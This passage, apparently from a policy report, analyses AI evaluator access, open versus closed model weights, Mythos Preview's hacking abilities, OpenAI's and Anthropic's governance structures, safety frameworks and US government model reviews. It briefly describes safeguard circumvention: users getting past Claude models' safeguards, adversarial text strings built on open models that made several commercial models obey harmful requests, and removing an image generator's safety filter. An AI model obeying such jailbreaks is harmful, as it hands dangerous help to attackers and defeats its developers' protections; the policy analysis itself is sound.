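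Two weeks earlier, METR had published a review under older and apparently worse terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, but Anthropic redacted nothing. This is probably because the reviewers had read only one internal report, while the later assessment drew on much more information that competitors would want. Deeper access gives evaluators better evidence for their conclusions, but they can publish a smaller share of it.

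Payment is another possible source of influence. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm, to evaluate it from the inside, though Anthropic acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better. METR depends less on any one company, having raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, according to its August 2026 announcement. But AI companies give METR access and tokens for its research. An evaluator that takes no fee can still lose its access, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with the companies that provide it.

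Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry, and work under standard terms so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor. They also want policymakers to set up a non-profit organisation to audit the auditors, with the government giving final approval to its standards. Some of these researchers work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which would gain business from more auditing, but these particular rules would restrict those organisations too.

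### Selected access and access for everyone

Anthropic justifies choosing its own evaluators by saying that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety. Some of the information could help criminals, and some of it, such as the amount of computing used in training, is commercially sensitive. This is a good reason to limit who reads the training records, but a much weaker one to limit who can test a model that is already on sale, or to ban people for testing it.

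A few trusted evaluators also cannot do everything an open field of researchers can. METR reported that much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were quite unsure how to put it together. In most sciences, other experts would examine and debate this evidence, but here readers have to rely on the judgment of a small team. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, EconoTimes reported.

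The selected evaluators also work on a narrow range of questions. OpenAI's first four projects concentrate on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. None is mainly about how chatbots affect their users, an area where Strauss and colleagues found that outsiders lacked data. Government institutes test some models under separate agreements, but they too have to choose what to study. Brundage and colleagues warn that even an accurate audit may become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models and software.

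In *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Chesterman and Loy (2026) argue that universities should stop trying to compete with companies at the frontier and concentrate on judging research and checking that others can reproduce it. This is a sensible division of labour, but universities can do their part only if they can keep using the models the research depends on.

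Developers could widen access at little cost by letting researchers use retired models. A retired model earns nothing, and Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released for as long as the company exists. A developer could run each retired model for researchers during one announced week a year, paying for the computing time and keeping the weights private. Researchers could then repeat experiments that they would otherwise have to take on trust.

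## When secrecy serves the public

A developer can cut off outsiders' access to a model it runs on its own servers at any time, but it can't take back weights it has published. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) made this difference central to its case for keeping some models closed.

### The argument for closure

The argument has three premises. Some models will be able to help people do serious harm, for instance by making it easier to build a biological weapon or attack a power grid. A developer can't recall or repair weights it has released. And a developer that keeps the weights can watch for misuse and cut it off. Seger and colleagues concluded that some future models would be too risky to release, "at least not initially". They accepted that openness had until then done much more good than harm, and that the models of 2023 were arguably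 not yet capable enough to enable the most extreme harms.

The best-supported premise is that a developer can't recall a model after releasing its weights. Anyone who downloaded Stable Diffusion, an image generator, could remove its safety filter by deleting one line of code. Retraining an open-weight language model for harmful purposes takes more skill and some suitable data, but the developer can't prevent it. If the developer publishes a repaired version, criminals have good reason to keep the old one. Released weights can also help people attack other models. Researchers used two open-weight models to design strings of text that made those models obey harmful requests, and the strings also worked on GPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard.

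Monitoring for misuse is a weaker reason for secrecy. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) points out that searching software for flaws is not in itself misuse, because defenders do it too. A monitor therefore has to guess the user's intent. Suppose 10 users in a million are attackers, and a monitor flags 90 percent of attackers and 0.1 percent of everyone else. It would flag nine attackers and about 1,000 innocent people, so the developer would have to investigate more than 100 accounts for each attacker it found. OpenAI did catch state-backed hackers using its models, but those cases don't show how much misuse went unnoticed.

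An incident in June 2026 tested both premises. After reports that users had got past the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign access. Anthropic had to take both models offline for more than two weeks, according to *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026). Although the safeguards had reportedly failed, the company could still withdraw the models, but only because it had not published their weights. The withdrawal also cut off every legitimate user. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, argued that the order undermined the administration's own effort to export American AI.

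### Marginal risk

A model can be dangerous even if releasing it adds little risk. Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask about marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that from existing technology or closed models. Releasing a model that gives accurate facts about a virus adds little risk if the same facts are on Wikipedia.

Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt a type of attack, and 20 succeed with existing tools. If a developer released a new model's weights, 30 would succeed. If it sold access instead, 24 would, because some attackers would get past the safeguards. Releasing the weights therefore adds ten successful attacks a year compared with existing tools, but only six compared with selling access. If a competitor will release an equally capable model in four months anyway, selling access instead of releasing the weights prevents about two successful attacks.

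That reasoning is weaker when many developers use it. Ten releases that each add three attacks look almost harmless one at a time, but together they add 30. Developers should therefore sometimes compare a new release with the tools of several years ago as well as with last month's.

Kapoor and colleagues divide the assessment into six steps, which they worked through for two kinds of misuse:

| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Faked sexual images of real people |
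|---|---|---|
| Threat | Criminals or states look for flaws to exploit | People target acquaintances or public figures |
| Risk without open models | Attackers already have automated tools | Photoshop and face-swapping programs already exist |
| Existing defences | Layered security and rewards for reporting flaws | Websites can take images down |
| Evidence of added risk | No known case of successful use | Vast numbers of images and several documented incidents |
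| Ease of new defences | Fairly easy, since defenders can use the same models | Hard, since the models can run on a phone |
| Main assumption or uncertainty | Defenders will keep having better tools | People will go on misusing models already released |

In early 2024 they judged the marginal risk to be low in the first case and considerable in the second. They examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left out or only partly covered some of the steps. These gaps don't show that release is safe. They acknowledge that an incomplete study may be sound, but that it can't establish added danger by itself.

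The disagreement is therefore partly about the burden of proof. Someone who starts from marginal risk will want evidence of added danger before anyone restricts a model, while someone who starts from the irreversibility of release will want evidence of safety before anyone releases one. Kapoor and colleagues do not settle this, since their framework does not cover unforeseen dangers or include a way to weigh a release's benefits against its risks.

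### Whether openness helps defenders

In July 2026, many technology companies signed an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They conceded that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that outside teams can find and repair flaws, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

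Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed with much of the letter but not with this part. In a statement Anthropic published, he wrote that openness seemed at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. His example was biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccines and other defences would take years to deploy.

Both sides have a point, because whether secrecy serves the public depends on how fast defenders can act. A company that finds a flaw in its software can often fix it within days, which blocks every attacker who needed that flaw. Wide access to a model that finds flaws may therefore help defenders, especially if they get it first. A new biological virus has no equivalent fix, so giving everyone the same model helps the attacker more. Whether a model should be open or closed is too broad a question when it can work on both software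 flaws and viruses.

### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first published only the smallest of its four versions. It feared that people would use the largest, which had 1.5 billion weights, to write fake news, impersonate others online and automate spam and abuse. It released larger versions in May and August while letting several outside research groups study the model. Also in August, two recent computer science graduates published their own copy of the largest version, made with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released the largest version in November, after reporting that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

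The flood of fake text that OpenAI feared did not follow. This may mean that the delay was unnecessary, or that the model was too weak to help propagandists much. The delay probably did not prevent the harm, because a copy of the model was available before the delay ended. OpenAI had identified a plausible threat but probably overestimated how much GPT-2 would add to it. The mistake was easy to correct, since OpenAI could still publish the model.

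### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had much more evidence for restricting Claude Mythos Preview. On April 7, 2026, the company announced that the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws and would not be released to the public. Instead, it gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, with up to $100 million in credits, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools.

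Outsiders could not check the claim themselves. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who complained about this and suspected hype. The UK's AI Security Institute did test the model, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. In one simulation, the model took over the whole target in three of ten attempts, and no other model had succeeded even once.

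Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence that June and assessed two skills separately. One was exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of this skill, and found Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had thought the two models equal, partly because they were using results from an earlier version of Mythos Preview.

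The evidence on discovering flaws was less clear. Serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations rose to 2.4 times the 2025 baseline in April and 3.6 times in May. But Glasswing had also paid for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The start-up AISLE claimed that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily audited code library that had already been checked with other AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

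This mixed result still supports the restriction. The clearest advance was in writing exploits, which attackers need more than defenders do, although defenders also use working exploits to confirm that a flaw is real. If older models were already good at finding flaws, defenders could do much of their work without access to Mythos Preview.

The main drawback was that Anthropic decided who counted as a defender. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes the programme as limited to a few major technology companies, so a small hospital or software firm had to rely on repairs made by others. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, says that companies choosing early users this way often included their own large customers. Two of CNBC's sources said the government had begun making such choices itself by July, though a White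 House official denied that it approved private companies' releases. The original limit did not last long. Anthropic launched Mythos 5, a slightly more capable successor, on June 9, with restrictions on its use.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose. They have not named any algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

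Responsible disclosure usually relies on a product's maker to fix the flaw. Here the flaw is in mathematics that many products share, so no single maker can fix it. But NIST, the US standards agency, has already approved "post-quantum" replacements that rest on different mathematics, and the companies report that their findings do not affect these. An organisation can switch to them without knowing what is wrong with its present system, so secrecy hinders defenders less here than it would with a jailbreak, which a company can hardly fix without seeing it.

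It still puts them at some disadvantage, because they don't know which systems to replace first. Bitcoin owners, for example, cannot tell from the statement whether the mathematics behind their digital signatures is affected. Official notices on December 2 had added to the confusion. The National Security Agency described a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information, while three agencies, including the NSA, reported no immediate and widespread threat in a joint notice, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the conflicting warnings had rattled markets.

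The case for withholding the methods is strong, because they could lead an attacker straight to the weaknesses, but it is weaker for the dates. The dates might help an adversary judge how hard the search was and might show competitors how capable the unreleased models are, but they would also let the public check the companies' statement that they had reported the weaknesses "promptly".

### The 2026 dispute over open weights

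Kimi K3 turned the argument about releasing weights into a political fight. In July 2026, senior officials in Washington considered sanctioning Chinese developers of open models, putting them on a trade blacklist and banning American cloud companies from doing business with them. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had cited national security in pushing for restrictions on Chinese competitors.

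Both companies' public positions were milder. OpenAI signed the open letter, and a spokesperson told Axios that progress in Chinese open-weight models was "not an argument against openness". OpenAI wanted a national framework for evaluating new models quickly, but had not explained how open models would fit into it. Anthropic did not sign, but Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and that one would not work, because the people most likely to misuse a model are not legitimate American businesses. He called open-weight models without dangerous abilities "a public good". He wanted tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

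Meta opposed restrictions on foreign open models. Nolan reports that Mark Zuckerberg argued in his August essay that the government should make it easier for American open models to compete.

David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, called the leading closed companies a duopoly by revenue, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). He and other critics also warned of regulatory capture, in which rules meant to protect the public instead serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. A safety test might do this if OpenAI could easily afford it but a start-up could not.

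Academic researchers had a different worry. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had advised the Biden White House, said in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* that losing access to all Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". But academics do not all agree about release, and both Kapoor and colleagues and Seger and colleagues include many university researchers.

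The government decided against a general ban. A framework that officials discussed with companies on August 4 covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities (Ramkumar, 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*). Their developers can voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before release. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) reports that open models are exempt and that the White House does not plan to publish the framework. By mid-October, the government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on the trade blacklist over distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). A government can still control chip sales after a developer has published a model's weights, and in November a Commerce Department rule tightened controls on sales to foreign data centres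 (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

The exemption is hard to reconcile with the argument about recall. If a government finds a danger in a closed model after release, it can order the company to withdraw the model, as the Commerce Department did in June. An open model cannot be recalled, so the only useful time to test it is before release. The exemption does little harm while open models remain well behind. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3's hacking skills were significantly below those of other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). But the exemption depends on how a developer releases a model, so it would still apply if an American open model caught up. Amodei's proposal to test all sufficiently capable models would avoid this problem, provided the threshold was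 high enough to exclude small developers.

### What a commercial motive proves

OpenAI and Anthropic would gain from restrictions on cheaper competitors, but opponents of these restrictions have commercial interests too. Nvidia, for example, wants to sell chips. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, points out that companies like Replit, which build products on other developers' models, want lower prices.

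The company's motive makes its word weaker evidence, because the company would probably say the same thing whether or not the danger was real. Its argument may still be true, but the evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as the British tests of Mythos Preview. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reached a similarly divided view in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*. It found Anthropic's concerns about hacking credible, but thought limits on access might favour large AI companies and would not stop sophisticated attackers.

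The August outcome is also evidence against a simple account of regulatory capture. The framework mostly affects OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and exempts their open-weight competitors, so if the closed companies were trying to write rules that burdened everyone else, they have failed so far.

### Telling protective secrecy from commercial secrecy

Since most secrets serve both purposes to some extent, the useful question is whether the public would want a particular limit even if it earned the company nothing. Four tests follow from the arguments above:

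- Does the company name a specific harm? Nobody can estimate the marginal risk of a threat that nobody has described.
- Do accountable outsiders see the evidence? A company with a commercial interest should not be the only judge, and neither should a contractor it can dismiss.
- Does the limit expire? The benefit of secrecy shrinks as defenders make repairs and other developers catch up, so a protective limit needs an end date or a condition for ending it.
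- Would the company keep the secret if it had no competitors? Nobody can observe this directly, but it is a bad sign if the information would be useful to competitors and almost useless to criminals.

| What the company withheld | Specific harm | Accountable outsiders | Expiry | Without competitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's largest version | Fake news, impersonation, spam | Some outside researchers | After nine months | Probably still withheld |
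| GPT-4's size, data and training method | None named | OpenAI planned to tell some third parties | None | Mostly published |
| General access to Mythos Preview | Hacking | British government testers | Successor launched after nine weeks, with restrictions | Probably still limited |
| Methods behind the cryptographic findings | Attacks on encryption | US government | None announced | Probably still withheld |

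The last column is a judgment, and the tests can give different results for different parts of one decision. The danger of hacking explains why Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview more than to its other models, but not why it withholds the weights of all its Claude models, including weak old ones. Withholding those weights is much easier to explain by commercial interest. Passing one test is also not enough to show that secrecy serves the public. Google DeepMind's six-month embargo on strategic papers has an end date, but its reported purpose was to keep useful work from competitors.

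Governments can fail these tests too. The White House has not published its framework for reviewing closed models, so outsiders cannot tell how it defines "state-of-the-art" hacking ability or whether it treats companies equally. Officials may need to keep test questions and results secret, but an attacker would learn little from the framework itself.

The cryptographic findings do worst on expiry. The companies could promise to publish their methods once the most important systems have switched to the new standards, and let an independent body decide when that has happened. If the weaknesses affect encryption, publication might have to wait longer, because an attacker who has recorded old messages could still use the methods to decrypt them after the switch.

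## Company structures and voluntary agreements

When a company promises to publish a method later or to hold back a dangerous model, outsiders can rely on the promise only if somebody can enforce it. Developers have tried several ways of giving others that power, including nonprofit control, special shares, written safety policies and agreements with the White House. How well each works depends on who can enforce it, what information they have, and what happens when keeping the promise costs the company money.

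### OpenAI's route from nonprofit to public benefit corporation

While OpenAI was only a nonprofit, its directors had a legal duty to pursue its mission. In the United States, ordinary members of the public can't sue a charity's directors for neglecting that duty. That power usually belongs to a state attorney general.

A nonprofit can't sell shares, so OpenAI raised capital through the profit-making company it created in 2019. The nonprofit controlled this company, and investors' returns were capped, at 100 times their money in the first round. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. A first-round investor whose $10 million stake grew to $3 billion would keep $1 billion, and the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion. The cap would have spread the gains from an extraordinary success, but it did little to restrain the company before then, because investors below the cap still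 gained from every extra dollar of profit.

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Many of them stood to make money from a planned sale of their shares. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. Whether or not the board was right about Altman, it lost despite having full legal authority, because the staff could have taken most of the company's value elsewhere.

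Investors then pressed for a more conventional structure. SoftBank disclosed in 2025 that its planned investment of up to $40 billion could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI had intended to end the nonprofit's control, but dropped that part of the plan in May after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California.

OpenAI completed its recapitalisation on October 28, 2025. Investors received ordinary shares with no cap on returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company, worth roughly $130 billion at the time, and a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The foundation appoints all the company's directors and can remove them.

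Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, listed her conditions in a Statement of No Objection, and California's, Rob Bonta, negotiated his own agreement with OpenAI. Under Delaware's conditions:

- On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
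- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, but can attend its meetings and receives the same safety information as its directors.
- Within a year, the foundation had to have at least two directors who were not also directors of the company.
- OpenAI must tell the attorney general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

These terms are stronger than a general duty to a mission, because they name a body that can stop a release and entitle its chair to information. But two separate directors can easily be a minority of the foundation's board, and the majority would then be supervising itself. Caution could also be expensive for the foundation, since a 10 percent fall in the company's value would have cost it about $13 billion at the time of the recapitalisation. And the advance notice an attorney general gets of governance changes does not include a model's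 safety test results.

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and funded it early on, sued over its departure from its original purpose. A jury rejected his $150 billion claim in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). That leaves the attorneys general as the outsiders best placed to hold OpenAI to its mission.

### What the law asks of a public benefit corporation

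OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public purpose the company chooses. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

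People who are affected but own no shares cannot sue over how directors balance a company's mission against shareholders' interests. Shareholders can, but in a private company they must together own at least 2 percent of the shares, which would be worth $30 billion at Anthropic's present valuation of $1.5 trillion. Once a company's shares trade on a stock exchange, $2 million worth is enough, or about 24,000 Anthropic shares at the offering price. Going public therefore greatly widened the group of people who can take Anthropic's directors to court, whether for neglecting the mission or for giving it too much weight.

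Neither group would find it easy to win. A court will accept a decision if the directors were informed, had no personal conflict of interest, and did something a person of sound judgment might approve. The company has to report on its public benefit only once every two years, and it can choose its own measures. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that the legal form permits directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them directly accountable to the public.

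Being a public benefit corporation may matter most when somebody offers to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Twitter in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Musk offered so much more than the directors' advisers thought Twitter was worth that refusing would have breached the directors' duty to shareholders, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to run a public forum. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered things other than the price. The difference is smaller in everyday decisions, because courts seldom overrule an ordinary company's directors either.

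Few public benefit corporations are publicly traded, and those that are, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than Anthropic. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that the real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly. She wondered whether competition from less restrictive Chinese models would make the American companies rethink their safeguards.

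### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic also created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes how the trust's special class of shares originally let it elect a growing number of directors over time. It can now elect a majority of the board. For the share offering, Anthropic also gave its seven co-founders a special share. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* had earlier reported that extra votes for the founders were meant to insulate them from outside shareholders.

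| Class of shares | Who holds them | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company that the co-founders own | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
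| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The founders' share also elects the directors the trust does not choose, so public investors normally choose none. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains two exceptions. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote, their share follows the split among Class A votes, which leaves the decision to the other shareholders. The share also disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders as members for 90 days.

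The trust has real power over who sits on the board. However, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that Anthropic explicitly denies the trustees authority over daily management and strategy. If they dislike a planned release, they can advise against it or, more slowly, replace directors. They do get advance notice of some major steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

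That post also shows that the trust was not fully using its right to appoint a majority of Anthropic's board. In early October 2026 it was entitled to choose four of the seven directors, but one of its seats had been empty since May. Its appointees therefore held three of the six filled seats, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the trust protects Anthropic's mission from outside investors much better than from the company's managers and staff, who own a lot of stock. OpenAI's crisis in 2023 suggests that employees can be as strong a commercial force as investors. Mowshowitz also considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. In October its four trustees were the head of a global health charity, the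 head of a national security institute, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. They may well be good at spotting bad management, but they would depend on others to tell them whether a model is dangerous.

The trustees choose their own successors, so no outsider can replace them for doing too little. As of October 7, neither the agreement that governs the trust nor a separate agreement that might limit how it votes was public. loops wanted Anthropic to publish both. Neither document would help anyone build or misuse a model, so there is little safety reason to withhold them.

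### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic (2026) priced its initial public offering at $83 a share on November 18. It offered 980 million shares, roughly 5 percent of the company, worth about $81 billion. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some investors might value the stock less because Anthropic has a legal duty to balance profit with other interests. But the final price was above the expected range, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Either few investors minded the duty, or they did not expect it to cost much.

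The filing gave them some reason to think so. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety. It will bring in outside evaluators, but it won't slow development unless the whole industry does. It also tells investors that it will lose to its competitors unless it succeeds in using AI to speed up its own research. Mowshowitz often criticizes AI companies, but his reading agrees with Amodei's public position that a slowdown must be collective, and with what Gan's model of the race would predict.

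Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about risks to everyone else. That is partly a result of the law, since such a filing exists to inform investors. It covers harm to the public mainly where that harm could also hurt the share price. But investors can sue if the filing misleads them, which makes it more reliable than a blog post, and anyone can read it. Selling shares to the public brought commercial pressure, but also a kind of transparency that the company can't withdraw when disclosure becomes inconvenient.

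Shareholders who can't outvote the founders can still sell their shares. If that lowers the share price, raising money and paying staff in stock become more expensive. Anthropic also has financial obligations regardless of what its shareholders think. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, so the leases equal more than six years of revenue at that rate.

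Before the offering, Anthropic also had about $131 billion on hand. If a safety problem delayed a model and cost the company a tenth of its revenue for three months, it would lose about $1.7 billion, which it could easily afford. Its structure gives the founders the freedom to accept short delays like this. A two-year pause would be very hard, because the company would still owe its suppliers for chips while revenue from its ageing models shrank.

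Anthropic has also promised to share its gains. It put 846.8 million shares, about 5 percent of the company, into a public benefit fund; they were worth about $70 billion at the offering price. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake. Like the OpenAI Foundation's stake, this money could do a lot of good, but it gives nobody a say in how Anthropic develops its models, and there will be more of it if Anthropic makes more profit.

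OpenAI may follow. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reports that the company submitted a confidential draft of the same kind of filing in June 2026 but had not decided when to sell shares. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* put the company's value at $852 billion. A public version of the filing would let outsiders compare how the two companies describe conflicts between safety and profit.

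### Safety frameworks under competition

Many developers also publish a safety framework, a policy that describes which dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do on finding them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to write one. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. The companies write these policies themselves and can change them at any time. Several changes have made the promises weaker or conditional:

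| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Added that one developer's security measures are worth much less if others do not adopt them |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Narrowed its security standard to exclude some theft by insiders, eight days before releasing the first model to which it applied that standard |
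| February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped its promise to pause alone if its safety measures fell behind its models |

The last change, to Anthropic's policy, is the clearest. The original version, from September 2023, required the company to stop training more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough in time. The 2026 version separated what the company would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while less careful developers continued, the world could end up less safe. That may be true, but the same argument applied in 2023, when the company made the promise and had much less to lose by keeping it.

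Some of the changes favor caution. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 before it had established that the model needed them, and in 2026 it did not release Mythos Preview to the general market. Its February 2026 policy also added regular risk reports, some of which are reviewed externally. OpenAI attached conditions to its clause about competitors: it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Companies have evidently kept promises even when doing so meant a delay or fewer customers, but Anthropic gave up the promise that could have made it fall behind the frontier.

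A conditional promise is not necessarily worse than an absolute one, since in Fudenberg and Koh's model the threat to speed up keeps both firms at a safe pace. But a company that judges for itself, on partial information, whether a competitor's safeguards are "comparable" can easily find a reason to relax its own.

Customers, employees and journalists can read a company's safety framework and complain when it changes, and a regulator might treat a false statement about safety as deception. But they can't see most of its safety tests, and a company that openly revises its framework before doing something the old version prohibited has not made a false statement.

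### Testing agreements and a private rulebook

In May 2026 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Government testers can see abilities that a company has not yet disclosed, and, unlike a hired auditor, they don't need the company's business. But the agreements are voluntary, and CAISI's direction changes with the administration. It was founded under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and its new director's predecessor reportedly held the job for four days.

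President Trump went further on June 2, when he ordered officials to write a framework for reviewing frontier models before release but ruled out mandatory licensing. Officials discussed the resulting framework, which is unpublished, with companies in August. Nolan (2026) reports some of its terms in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. Developers would submit models nearly ready for launch, and the government would hold them in secure facilities, log who used them and limit access by the developer's own employees. Limiting employees' access could reduce the danger from models that companies use only in-house, but it would also give companies a reason not to volunteer.

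A review of this kind is less voluntary than it looks. That June, the government had used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, and a developer who declines a review can't be sure that the government won't restrict its next model. Nolan reports that Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that favours light regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". If he is right, the government can penalise a company for refusing, but the company has no published standard against which to challenge the decision.

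Smaller and open-source developers objected that a handful of large companies were shaping the rules. The exemption for open models gives their developers some advantage by sparing them a delay of up to 30 days. If closed models lead by about four months, delaying them for the full 30 days would shorten that lead by a quarter. But some of these developers feared that customers would prefer closed models because the government had reviewed them, and companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit their models for review. Opening the review to any developer who asks, with the same tests and deadlines, would address much of this complaint, though it would not help developers with too few staff to take part.

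*'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) found no clear official reason for the secrecy. There is a reasonable case for some of it. A company will disclose more about an unreleased model if competitors can't learn its abilities or launch date. Trump's order also allows officials to classify the tests that determine which models qualify, and publishing them could show attackers which abilities worry the government most. A developer who knew the exact threshold might also adjust a model to score just below it.

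That last argument is a stronger reason not to tell the companies than not to tell the public. The participating companies could adjust their models, yet they saw the draft, while independent researchers who might notice such adjustments did not. According to Nolan's source, even participants lacked clear definitions of "state-of-the-art" and "national-security risk". SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had called for "defined criteria, timelines" in a national framework. The government could at least publish who qualifies, how long a review takes and how a developer can appeal.

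### The White House accord

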